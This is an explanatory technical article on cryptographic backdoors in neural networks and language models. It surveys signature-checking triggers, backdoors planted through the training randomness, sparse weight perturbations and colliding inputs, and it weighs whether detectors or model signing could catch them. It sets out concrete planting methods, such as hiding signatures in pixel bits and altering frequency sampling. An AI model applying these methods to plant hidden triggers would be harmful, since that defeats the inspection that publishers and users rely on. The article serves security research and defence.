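With 20 groups, a random image meets the condition with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million. A tester who tries a million random images therefore has a good chance of finding a trigger:

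$$1 - (1 - 2^{-20})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.61.$$

With 128 groups, a tester who had tried a billion images per second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a trigger. The attacker still has to change at most 129 of the image's 150,528 values, each by 1.

But anyone who reads the network can find this backdoor's checking circuit and the secret pattern in it. Someone who knows how the attacker formed the groups can also work out the pattern from a single triggered image, because every triggered image matches it.

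### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature removes the second weakness. The attacker runs KeyGen, the algorithm from the first section that produces a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. They build Verify and the public key into the network and keep the private key as the backdoor key. The network treats each input as three parts: a bit $y$ that encodes the answer the attacker wants, a space $\sigma$ for a signature, and everything else, $w$. It then computes

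$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\,(w,y),\,\sigma) = \text{accept},\\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To make an image trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$, signs $(w, y)$ with the private key and writes the signature into the lowest bits reserved for it. A signature from the common scheme Ed25519 has 512 bits, so it takes up the lowest bits of about 0.3% of the image's values. About half of those bits will already be correct by chance, so the attacker has to change about 256 values by 1 each.

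Suppose a tester finds an image on which $\tilde h$ and the original classifier $h$ disagree. According to the formula, this happens only if Verify accepts, so the image contains a valid signature. The tester doesn't have the private key, so they must have forged the signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can do this, except with negligible probability. A tester who can only send inputs will therefore get the same answers the clean model would have given.

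The argument still holds if the tester can read the weights, because a public key doesn't help anyone forge signatures. Trigger inversion, the guided search that worked best in the TrojAI programme, would therefore fail. The same reasoning shows the backdoor is non-replicable, since each new triggered image would need a new signature. The proof requires only that secure signature schemes exist, and cryptographers can build these from any function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

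A tester who reads the network can still see that it contains a signature check, which ordinary classifiers don't need. The tester therefore wins the white-box game without finding a trigger, and a publisher has enough reason to refuse to sign the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the circuit look more natural. They used a signature scheme in which verification mostly checks whether certain sums are close to a multiple of a number $q$. A neuron that computes $\sin(\pi z/q)$ can do this directly, because the sine is zero exactly when $z$ is a multiple of $q$. The whole check then fits into four layers. They do not claim to have proved that this hides the circuit, and sine neurons would stand out in most image classifiers.

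Fine-tuning is also unlikely to remove the circuit. The signature check rejects every image that the publisher can produce. If the circuit uses neurons that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so training provides no signal for adjusting them.

### The signature backdoor in practice

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature-based backdoor for image classifiers. They ran the signature check alongside the network and hid the message and signature in the lowest bits of the pixels. They tested it with Ed25519 and with Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A Dilithium2 signature has 19,360 bits, far too many to hide this way in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

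The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with the signature in the right place and in the wrong place.

| Dataset | Signature scheme | Signature in the wrong place | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The figures for a misplaced signature are identical to the clean model's. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The 0.80% accuracy is lower because the backdoor moves the answer away from the correct one.

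Checking for signatures was slow. With Dilithium2, extracting the message and signature from an image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it with ResNet-18. The model has to do this for every image, because any of them might carry a signature. A bank that timed the model's answers might therefore become suspicious. The proof doesn't cover this, because the tester in the black-box game sees only the answers, not how long they took. Ngo and colleagues suggest that faster decoding would reduce the delay.

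Their version also appears to lack non-replicability, although their paper includes a proof of it. The message they sign contains only a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label. Someone who intercepts a triggered image could therefore copy the message and signature into the same positions in another image, and they would pass the check. In the original construction, the signature covers everything else in the image, so a copied signature would fail. But any later change to the image, such as compressing it again, would also break the trigger.

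### Hiding a direction in random numbers

To survive the white-box game, a backdoor must leave nothing in the weights that an efficient tester could recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for Random Fourier Features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a network with one layer of $m$ cosine neurons:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

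Here $\mathrm{sgn}$ returns $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the sign of the sum, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $g_i$ and $x$. An honest trainer draws each frequency vector $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and each shift $b_i$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the weights $w_i$.

The attacker first picks a secret vector $\omega$ as the backdoor key, then draws the frequencies from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i, \omega\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 1.5 or 7.5. The attacker does everything else honestly, with the same data and training program.

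To trigger the backdoor, Activate adds the key to the input, $x' = x + \omega$. Inside each cosine, this adds some number of full turns plus a half turn. Full turns make no difference, and a half turn reverses the sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(z + k + \tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi z) \quad \text{for every whole number } k.$$

All the cosines change sign together, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. An example with three neurons:

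| Neuron | Weight | $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ | Cosine for $x$ | $\langle g_i, \omega\rangle$ | Cosine for $x + \omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.5 | −0.95 |

The weighted sum is 2.26 for $x$ and −2.26 for $x + \omega$. In a model without the backdoor, $\langle g_i, \omega\rangle$ might be 0.2 for one neuron and 1.9 for the next, so the cosines would shift by unrelated amounts. In the backdoored model, these inner products are only close to half-integers, so the proof also assumes that the sum for an ordinary input is never extremely close to zero.

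The key can be sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. For a model with 10,000 inputs, one permitted choice changes 100 of them and gives $\omega$ a length of 20.

Researchers call the altered distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Along the secret direction, the frequency vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which are 0.05 apart when the key has length 20. From other directions, the vectors look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud. The layers hardly change the vectors' averages or variances, so tests for unusual values of either don't detect them.

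### Only the random coins are altered

The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the contractor ran exactly the agreed program on the agreed data, but a dishonest contractor could truthfully supply one. Even if the contractor revealed all the random numbers, the bank could not tell them from honestly generated ones. Searching the training data would not help either, because this backdoor enters through the training randomness and needs no poisoned labels, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

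However, the attacker has to replace the random number generator or its output, because choosing a convenient seed for an honest generator would not be enough. In one implementation of this attack, an honest frequency vector was close enough to a half-integer about 20% of the time. The chance that 1,200 honest vectors would all qualify for a given key is about 1 in $10^{839}$, so trying seeds would never produce them. If the company records the seed, someone who reruns the honest generator with it will get different numbers from the attacker's, which is why the source of the randomness matters for the countermeasures.

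### Why detection would break lattice cryptography

The white-box proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

That problem is Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. Either every $z$ is random, or

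$$z = \gamma\langle y, u\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $u$ is a secret direction, $\gamma$ is a large scaling factor (unrelated to the distance limit above) and $e$ is a small random error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to decide which kind of pairs it received.

In the pairs of the second kind with $z$ close to ½, the vectors $y$ have $\gamma\langle y, u\rangle$ close to a half-integer. With $\omega = \gamma u$, these vectors are the frequencies the attacker needs. To make the key sparse, the attacker places them in a few randomly chosen coordinates and fills the others with ordinary Gaussian numbers.

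Suppose now that some efficient tester can win the white-box game. It could also tell Gaussian vectors from pancakes:

1. Take a list of vectors that are either all Gaussian or all pancakes.
2. Use them as the frequencies of a Random Fourier Features network and train its weights in the normal way.
3. Give the network to the tester.
4. If the tester answers "backdoored", conclude that the vectors were pancakes.

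Step 2 produces exactly what Train does when the vectors are Gaussian, and exactly what Backdoor does when they are pancakes. So these four steps give the right answer as often as the tester does. Bruna, Regev and others proved in 2021 that an efficient method for solving CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the distance between the two closest points of a lattice. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in high dimensions, even with a quantum computer, and much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers depends on this difficulty.

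This is strong evidence, because many cryptographers have tried to solve lattice problems efficiently and failed. But the proof describes what happens as the number of dimensions grows, so it doesn't establish how many inputs a particular model needs before the backdoor is safe from a determined tester.

Anyone who has an original input and its triggered version can also recover the secret $\omega$ by subtracting one from the other, and can then trigger any input they like. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both non-replicable and undetectable in the white-box game.

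### What a working version showed

Their paper contains no code for any of this. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the whole attack, from drawing the frequencies to triggering the trained model, using only two standard Python libraries for scientific computing. The researchers, who work at Old Dominion University and a laboratory of the US National Security Agency, conclude that ordinary programming skills are enough to build the backdoor.

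Their main test used a model with 64 inputs and 1,200 cosine neurons, and a key that changed ten of the inputs. The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs and a clean one on 68.4%. At first the key flipped only 86.9% of the answers, because the program accepted frequencies within 0.1 of a half-integer and the small errors added up over 1,200 neurons. Collins and colleagues then reduced the tolerance to 0.001:

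| Tolerance | Sampling method | Answers flipped by the real key | Answers flipped by a random key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Draw and discard | 86.9% | 48.9% |
| 0.001 | Draw and discard | 99.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.001 | Exact formula | 99.9% | 50.0% |

The first sampling method draws ordinary vectors and throws away those that fall outside the tolerance, so it is very slow when the tolerance is small. The exact formula produces a suitable vector every time.

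The researchers compared the backdoored model with a clean one using six statistical tests, three on the frequencies and three on the model's answers. None showed a significant difference. This held for models with up to 128 inputs and for keys that changed up to half of the inputs.

These tests are weaker evidence than they may seem. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the researchers also compared two clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests don't easily produce false positives, but not that they would detect a backdoor. Planting a crude backdoor that the tests ought to catch would have been a better check. The tests also check for general anomalies, whereas a serious tester would use an algorithm designed to find the hidden direction. Because only ten inputs are altered, such an algorithm might succeed. Collins and colleagues say that nobody should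 treat these sizes as cryptographically secure.

Random keys flipped about half of the answers on these models. The real key makes the flip reliable, but someone without it could try a few random shifts instead. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a related objection, that an efficient attacker can do better without this key than with it.

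### The ReLU version

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each neuron has a random vector $g_i$. For an input $x$, the network averages $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$ over all neurons and outputs $+1$ if the average exceeds a threshold.

An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. The attacker adds some variance along a secret sparse direction $s$ of length 1:

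$$g_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\; I + \theta\, s s^{\top}),$$

where $I$ stands for the equal variance in all directions and $\theta$ sets the size of the addition. Deciding whether a list of vectors contains such a direction is a version of a problem called Sparse PCA. For suitable sizes, it is hard if the planted clique problem is hard, which asks whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a large random network. Cryptographers have studied this problem less as a basis for security than they have lattices, though no efficient algorithm for it is known either.

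To trigger the backdoor, Activate adds a multiple of the secret direction to the input, $x' = x + \lambda s$. This makes the values $\langle g_i, x'\rangle$ vary more. Because the neurons set negative values to zero, more variation raises their average output, which is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ when the values have standard deviation $\sigma$. The trigger can turn a rejection into an approval, but not the reverse.

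Some arithmetic suggests that this key gives its holder little advantage. For inputs of length 1 at right angles to $s$, with $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, an ordinary input gives an average of about 0.40, and the trigger raises it to 1.20. But adding almost any other vector of length 2 at right angles to the input raises the average to about 0.89. A threshold that separates ordinary inputs from each other must be near 0.40, so an applicant without the key could also cross it this way.

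Both white-box proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer. They also require weights that an honest trainer would draw from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes.

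## Do the undetectability proofs apply to deployed models?

The 2022 white-box proofs cover networks with one layer of random cosine neurons, which companies don't deploy, so they don't show whether a publisher could find a backdoor in an image classifier or a language model. Several groups have since tried to extend the undetectability guarantee to more ordinary networks, but so far nobody has proved it for a language model trained in the usual way.

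### Five later constructions

In 2024 Kalavasis and others extended undetectable backdoors to a broad class of neural networks, including language models. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the attacker converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, uses cryptography to hide the backdoor in it and converts the result back into a network. The scrambling is meant to ensure that someone who reads the weights learns little more than someone who can only query the model.

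Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and that the proof compares the backdoored network with "honest" networks that also contain obfuscated circuits. Publishers have no ordinary reason to obfuscate a model, so one that contained such circuits would look suspicious with or without a backdoor.

Draguns and others, also in 2024, built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They call the backdoor "unelicitable" because even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently find an input that sets it off. Eggen and colleagues note that it is not undetectable, however. A publisher might recognise the added machinery and refuse to sign, as with the signature-checking circuit in the previous section.

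Three constructions from 2026 come closer to ordinary networks: Sparse Backdoor from *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the latent-space backdoor of Eggen and colleagues, and the colliding inputs of Bogdanov and colleagues.

| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | Assumption | What the key holder gains | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (2024) | Neural networks and language models, if the honest ones are obfuscated too | Any efficient tester with the weights | Secure obfuscation exists | Control over answers to triggered inputs | None on real models |
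| Unelicitable triggers (2024) | Transformers | Inspectors may detect it, but cannot efficiently find a trigger | The built-in cryptography is secure | A trigger that nobody else can find | Cryptographic modules compiled into transformer weights |
| Sparse Backdoor (May 2026) | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Any efficient tester who compares it with a noise-added copy | Sparse PCA is hard | A chosen wrong category | Three architectures, three datasets |
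| Latent-space backdoor (May 2026) | Trained image classifiers | Practical testers without a clean copy | Conjecture, no proof | One category mistaken for another | Two architectures, four datasets |
| Colliding inputs (July 2026) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Any tester, even with unlimited computing, beyond a small advantage | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for the key's value | Different inputs with nearly equal outputs | A first test on pictures of clothing |

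### Sparse Backdoor

This attack starts from a finished image classifier. The classifier has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each category. The attacker leaves the encoder alone:

1. They choose a secret sparse direction $s$ among the features and search for a faint pattern that pushes the features of any image along $s$. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels.
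2. In the fully connected layers, they pick some neurons and change the weights $w_j$ of each one to $w_j + \eta_j + \xi_j s$. Here $\eta_j$ is random noise in every direction, and $\xi_j$ is a random number that sets how strongly the neuron reacts to $s$.
3. In the last layer, they give the largest $\xi_j$ to the category they want. An image with the pattern then raises that category's score the most.

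The noise $\eta_j$ does nothing for the attack. The researchers add it because a proof needs a clean model to compare with, and the weights of a trained network follow no known distribution. They therefore define "clean" as the original model plus the noise:

$$\text{clean: } w_j + \eta_j \qquad\qquad \text{backdoored: } w_j + \eta_j + \xi_j s.$$

The argument is that the noise almost never changes the model's answer, so a sound detector must accept the noise-added model. The remaining task is to decide whether some random vectors vary more along a hidden sparse direction, which is the Sparse PCA problem behind the 2022 ReLU backdoor. If that problem is hard, a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't show that it shrinks fast enough to count as negligible.

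The researchers tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), training ten models for each combination:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
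| House numbers (SVHN) | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

After fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 for two of the architectures, but its success rate fell to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers.

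The accuracy columns are a problem for the guarantee that no efficient tester can tell the two kinds of model apart, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, the noise-only models stayed within a few tenths of a point of 94.3%, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2%. A tester who flagged every model below 93.5% would probably have caught most of the backdoored ones with almost no false alarms. The two kinds of model came within half a point of each other only for the ViT on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

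The theorem itself may still be true, because it concerns the limit of ever wider layers. It requires the ratio $\theta$ between the variance of $\xi_j$ and that of the noise to be much smaller than

$$k\,\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of non-zero entries in $s$ and $N$ the number of changed neurons. For ResNet-18, with $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and $N = 10$, this comes to about 17. From the reported settings, $\theta$ was at least 9,200. The researchers reply that $\theta/k$ did not grow systematically with $d$ across their three architectures, which is compatible with the theorem. But three fixed sizes cannot confirm a statement about a limit, and at these sizes the hidden direction was anything but faint.

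A defender with the original weights could exploit this by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights. For ResNet-18, that leaves ten difference vectors with 512 entries each. If they contain only noise, any two should be nearly at right angles. With $\theta = 9{,}200$, on average about 95% of their squared length lies along $s$, so most of them point in nearly the same or opposite directions, which a few lines of code would show.

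The defender doesn't need this calculation, because comparing hashes shows that someone has changed the file. In the theorem, the tester may know the original weights but must decide whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise. No honest publisher adds such noise to a finished model, so either answer is a reason to reject the file. Eggen and colleagues similarly object that training does not naturally produce the noise-added reference distribution.

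All of this assumes that somebody has kept a clean copy of the model. If an insider applied the attack to the last checkpoint of a training run, the company could compare the release with an earlier checkpoint. A customer who gets the model from a dishonest contractor has no clean copy to compare it with.

The proof also has a gap. It treats the changed neurons as independent random samples, but the attacker deliberately gives the largest $\xi_j$ to the target category. In the experiments, the researchers also gave the most negative values to the target's strongest competitors. They argue that this ordering doesn't help anyone who doesn't know $s$. This is plausible, but the reduction to Sparse PCA doesn't prove it.

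They also ran Neural Cleanse and two newer trigger-inversion tools. The share of models flagged differed by an average of 12 percentage points between backdoored and noise-only models. With ten models of each kind, chance alone could produce a difference of about that size, so the tools essentially failed to distinguish the two kinds. However, none of the tools compares accuracies or looks for a common direction in the weight changes.

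### Backdoors along directions the model has learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference by not offering a proof of undetectability. They assume a customer who pays someone else to train a model and has no clean copy of it.

The contractor adds an extra layer just before the output and trains the network honestly. They then collect the layer's activations for two categories, say car and truck, and find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. They take the direction perpendicular to this boundary, set its smaller entries to zero, and use the result as the secret key $\nu$. Next, they stretch the layer's weights along $\nu$ and merge the layer into the output layer, so the finished network has a normal architecture. Finally, they search for a faint image pattern that pushes cars along $\nu$ and across the boundary.

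The researchers hope the change blends in, since a network that can distinguish cars from trucks must already have some direction that separates them. They conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can distinguish the stretched weights from ordinary ones, even if the tester knows the strength of the stretch and can estimate $\nu$, but they acknowledge that they cannot yet say which settings are suitable. The 2022 proofs don't carry over, because they relied on a random key and on clean weights with a known distribution.

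The table gives six of the sixteen results. Clipping is a simple defence that limits the most extreme weights as much as possible without losing more than 5% accuracy.

| Model | Intended mistake | Trigger works on clean model | On backdoored model | After clipping | Accuracy before and after backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basophil as eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 73% | 98%, 98% |
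| ResNet-18 | Erythroblast as basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 54% | 98%, 97% |
| ResNet-18 | Lymphocytes as debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 35% | 93%, 87% |
| ViT | Basophil as eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 92% | 99%, 99% |
| ViT | Car as truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95%, 94% |
| ViT | Fat as background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 94%, 94% |

For cars and fat tissue, the trigger works almost as well on the clean model, so it is an ordinary adversarial example and the contractor gained very little by changing the weights. The backdoor makes much more difference for basophils.

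Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable, but their figures are less clear. Neural Cleanse missed all sixteen backdoors. Clipping, however, reduced the success rates of the erythroblast and lymphocyte attacks to nearly the rate at which the trigger fools a clean model, so it removed most of the backdoor's effect. They also call the loss of accuracy minimal, but one of the ResNet-18 models fell from 93% to 84%.

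### Inputs that collide

The white-box backdoors in the previous section are hidden only from testers with limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that their backdoored models are statistically almost the same as honest ones, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester tell them apart.

Their network first multiplies the input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, by a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The remaining layers $g$ then process the result, so $M(x) = g(Ax)$. The proof needs three conditions:

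- The trainer draws $A$ at random from a Gaussian distribution and never trains it.
- The layers in $g$ roughly preserve distances, so that inputs that are far apart stay apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. They draw each row $r$ of the matrix honestly and then shift it slightly along $z$:

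$$a = r + \frac{b - \langle r, z\rangle}{n}\, z,$$

where $b$ is a tiny random number. The new row satisfies $\langle a, z\rangle = b$, so it is almost at right angles to $z$. Take $n = 4$, $z = (1, -1, 1, 1)$, $r = (0.5, -1.2, 0.3, -0.8)$ and $b = 0$. Then $\langle r, z\rangle = 1.2$, and the formula subtracts 0.3 times $z$, which gives $a = (0.2, -0.9, 0, -1.1)$. In this small example every entry moves by 0.3. For an image with 150,528 values, the typical shift is below 0.003.

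Since $Az$ is almost zero, $A(x+z)$ is almost equal to $Ax$, and the model gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$. The same is true when a multiple of $z$ is added, such as $50z$, although $x + 50z$ is a visibly different image.

The change is hard to detect because honest matrices already have such directions. There are $2^n$ possible lists of signs, and for a random matrix many of them happen to give a result close to zero. If $N(A)$ is the number of such lists for a matrix $A$, the attacker's method produces $A$ more or less often than honest drawing does, by the factor

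$$\frac{N(A)}{\text{average of } N}.$$

If $N$ were the same for every matrix, the two methods would be identical. $N$ varies a little, which gives a tester an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. So even someone with enough computing power to find $z$ would learn little from it, because an honest model contains similar lists.

An advantage of $\sqrt{m/n}$ is small but not cryptographically negligible. If the first layer compresses those 150,528 values to about 1,500 numbers, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1, or ten percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. To reduce it to one percentage point, the layer would have to compress the image to 15 numbers, and few useful models could work with that.

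The theorem's conditions on the network are also restrictive. A language model usually begins with a trained table that assigns a vector to each token, rather than the fixed random matrix the theorem requires. Ordinary ReLU neurons break the distance condition because they turn all negative numbers into zero. An output with fewer than $m$ numbers, such as the ten scores of a typical classifier, also breaks it. The theorem suits models that output a long list of numbers for comparing images or documents.

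The key holder also cannot choose the output. In the loan example, the contractor could find a different application that gets nearly the same score as a given one, but could not turn a rejection into an approval. Near-identical outputs can still cause harm in systems that compare inputs, for example by making two different files look like copies.

Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest that an honest publisher could plant $z$ and later reveal it as proof of having trained the model, since nobody else could efficiently find such a list. Anyone could check the claim with two queries, one on an input of zeros and one on $z$.

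### Does the key help its holder?

A backdoor could be undetectable and still be useless, if an attacker without the key can do the same damage. The 2022 paper did not analyse this. Bogdanov and colleagues measure it for collisions with a quantity they call backdoor strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest output gap an efficient attacker can find without the key}}{\text{largest output gap the key holder is left with}}.$$

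If the key holder's pairs never differ by more than 0.001 and the closest pair anyone else can find differs by 1, the strength is 1,000. A strength below 1 means that an attacker does better without the key. They prove that the strength of their own backdoor grows like $2^{n/m}$, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. With the hundredfold compression above, the strength is about $10^{30}$, before some much smaller corrections.

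They report that the 2022 Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing it. A rough calculation shows why. If someone shifts an input by a random vector of length $r$, the correlation between the cosine neurons' values before and after the shift is

$$e^{-2\pi^2 r^2}.$$

For $r = 1$ this is about three in a billion, so the shift scrambles the neurons completely and the model's answer changes about half the time. Ten random shifts will all fail to change the answer only about one time in a thousand. The example key in the previous section had length 20, so the key holder makes a change twenty times as long as these shifts to get an effect that people without the key can get with a few guesses. Collins and colleagues' results with random keys are consistent with this.

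The proof of undetectability still holds despite this objection. A tester cannot tell whether the contractor planted the key, but the bank in the example should worry about the model's fragility whether or not anyone did. The calculation does not apply to the signature backdoor, whose holder can choose the model's answer by changing a few hundred pixel values by 1 each.

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for Sparse Backdoor. Its trigger fooled clean models 0.3% to 29% of the time, but the researchers had designed that trigger for the backdoored model. A fairer test would let an attacker search for the best pattern against the clean model, under the same limit of 24 brightness levels.

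### When a defender can learn the rule

Kaneko summarises a 2025 paper by Christiano and others about a game in which an attacker chooses a backdoored function from some class and a defender must recognise a trigger when it arrives. The paper shows that an efficient defence exists if an efficient program can learn any function in the class from examples. It also uses obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works in general for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated circuits, so the first result does not automatically apply to them.

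Kaneko's own theorem, from October 2026, concerns attackers who can poison only the labels. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker may know $V$ and choose which kinds of input to use, but $V$ may influence training only through the labels. The program, its settings and its random numbers must not depend on $V$, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later operates.

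Suppose the attacker feeds $m$ labelled examples into a training program and gets a model that misbehaves when $V(x) = 1$ and behaves normally otherwise. One can then test whether a new input is a trigger by running the model on it, so the training program has learned $V$ from $m$ examples. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of their own can run the same program and learn $V$ equally well. If no efficient program can learn $V$, the attacker's training program can't either, and the backdoor won't work on new triggers.

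Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The hard rule is a version of a problem closely related to Learning With Errors.

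The attacker and defender received the same number of examples. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other inputs. The ranges cover the four models, and guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | Poisoned triggers | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| Learnable | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| Learnable | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
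| Hard | 10 | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so although ordinary training failed on this rule, another method might succeed.

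The same result held for three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns of words. With enough labelled examples, the defender recognised these triggers with 80% to 88% accuracy, in each case within two percentage points of the attacker's model's accuracy.

### Reconstructing a rule and detecting a backdoor

This helps little before signing, as the spam filter shows. The company could easily learn the rule "contains the phrase violet stapler" from a few dozen messages marked as triggers, but it has no such messages and no reason to think that any exist. Kaneko states explicitly that the theorem covers only reconstructing the rule from labelled examples, not noticing that a model has a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour.

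A defender can sometimes get the examples from the model itself. In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if an input contained every phrase in a secret set, which ranged in size from one to ten. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion tool to propose likely triggers and labelled them by watching how the backdoored model reacted. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed. The tool searched for inputs that produced the attacker's fixed sentence, so this defender already knew what the backdoor did.

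The theorem is more useful after an incident. If the attacker only poisoned labels and investigators collect enough real triggers from logs, cryptography can't stop the investigators from learning the whole rule and blocking triggers they haven't yet seen. The theorem doesn't contradict the 2022 proofs, whose backdoors enter through the random numbers or the network's structure, which an insider may control but someone who only plants web pages does not.

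### What would follow for an honest signer

Suppose that a backdoor is undetectable in the white-box sense, and that an honest publisher wants to sign only clean models.

1. Before signing, the publisher inspects the finished model with some efficient procedure, which may combine scanners, tests and reading the weights. The procedure ends in "sign" or "refuse".
2. Such a procedure is a tester in the guessing game, with "refuse" as its accusation. If no efficient tester has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then
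$$\big|\Pr[\text{signs a backdoored model}] - \Pr[\text{signs a clean model}]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$
3. A publisher that signs 99% of clean models, with $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, therefore signs at least 98.9% of backdoored ones. It can refuse more backdoored models only by refusing clean ones almost equally often.
4. The signature then tells a user almost nothing about the backdoor. If one model in 1,000 had it before inspection, about one signed model in 1,000 has it afterwards.
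5. Verification cannot improve on this, because it checks only that the files are the ones the publisher signed.

The proofs' steps are valid for any model, but they rest on premises that nobody has established for large language models. The most important premise is that someone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a model that otherwise comes from normal training. The obfuscation result covers language models only if the ones without backdoors are obfuscated too. Unelicitable triggers limit testing, because a publisher could try inputs forever without setting off the backdoor. The publisher might still notice the backdoor's mechanism in the weights.

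A proof for ordinary language models would also need a formula that describes clean weights after months of training, and nobody has one. Sparse Backdoor uses artificial noise in place of this formula, and the latent-space backdoor uses a conjecture.

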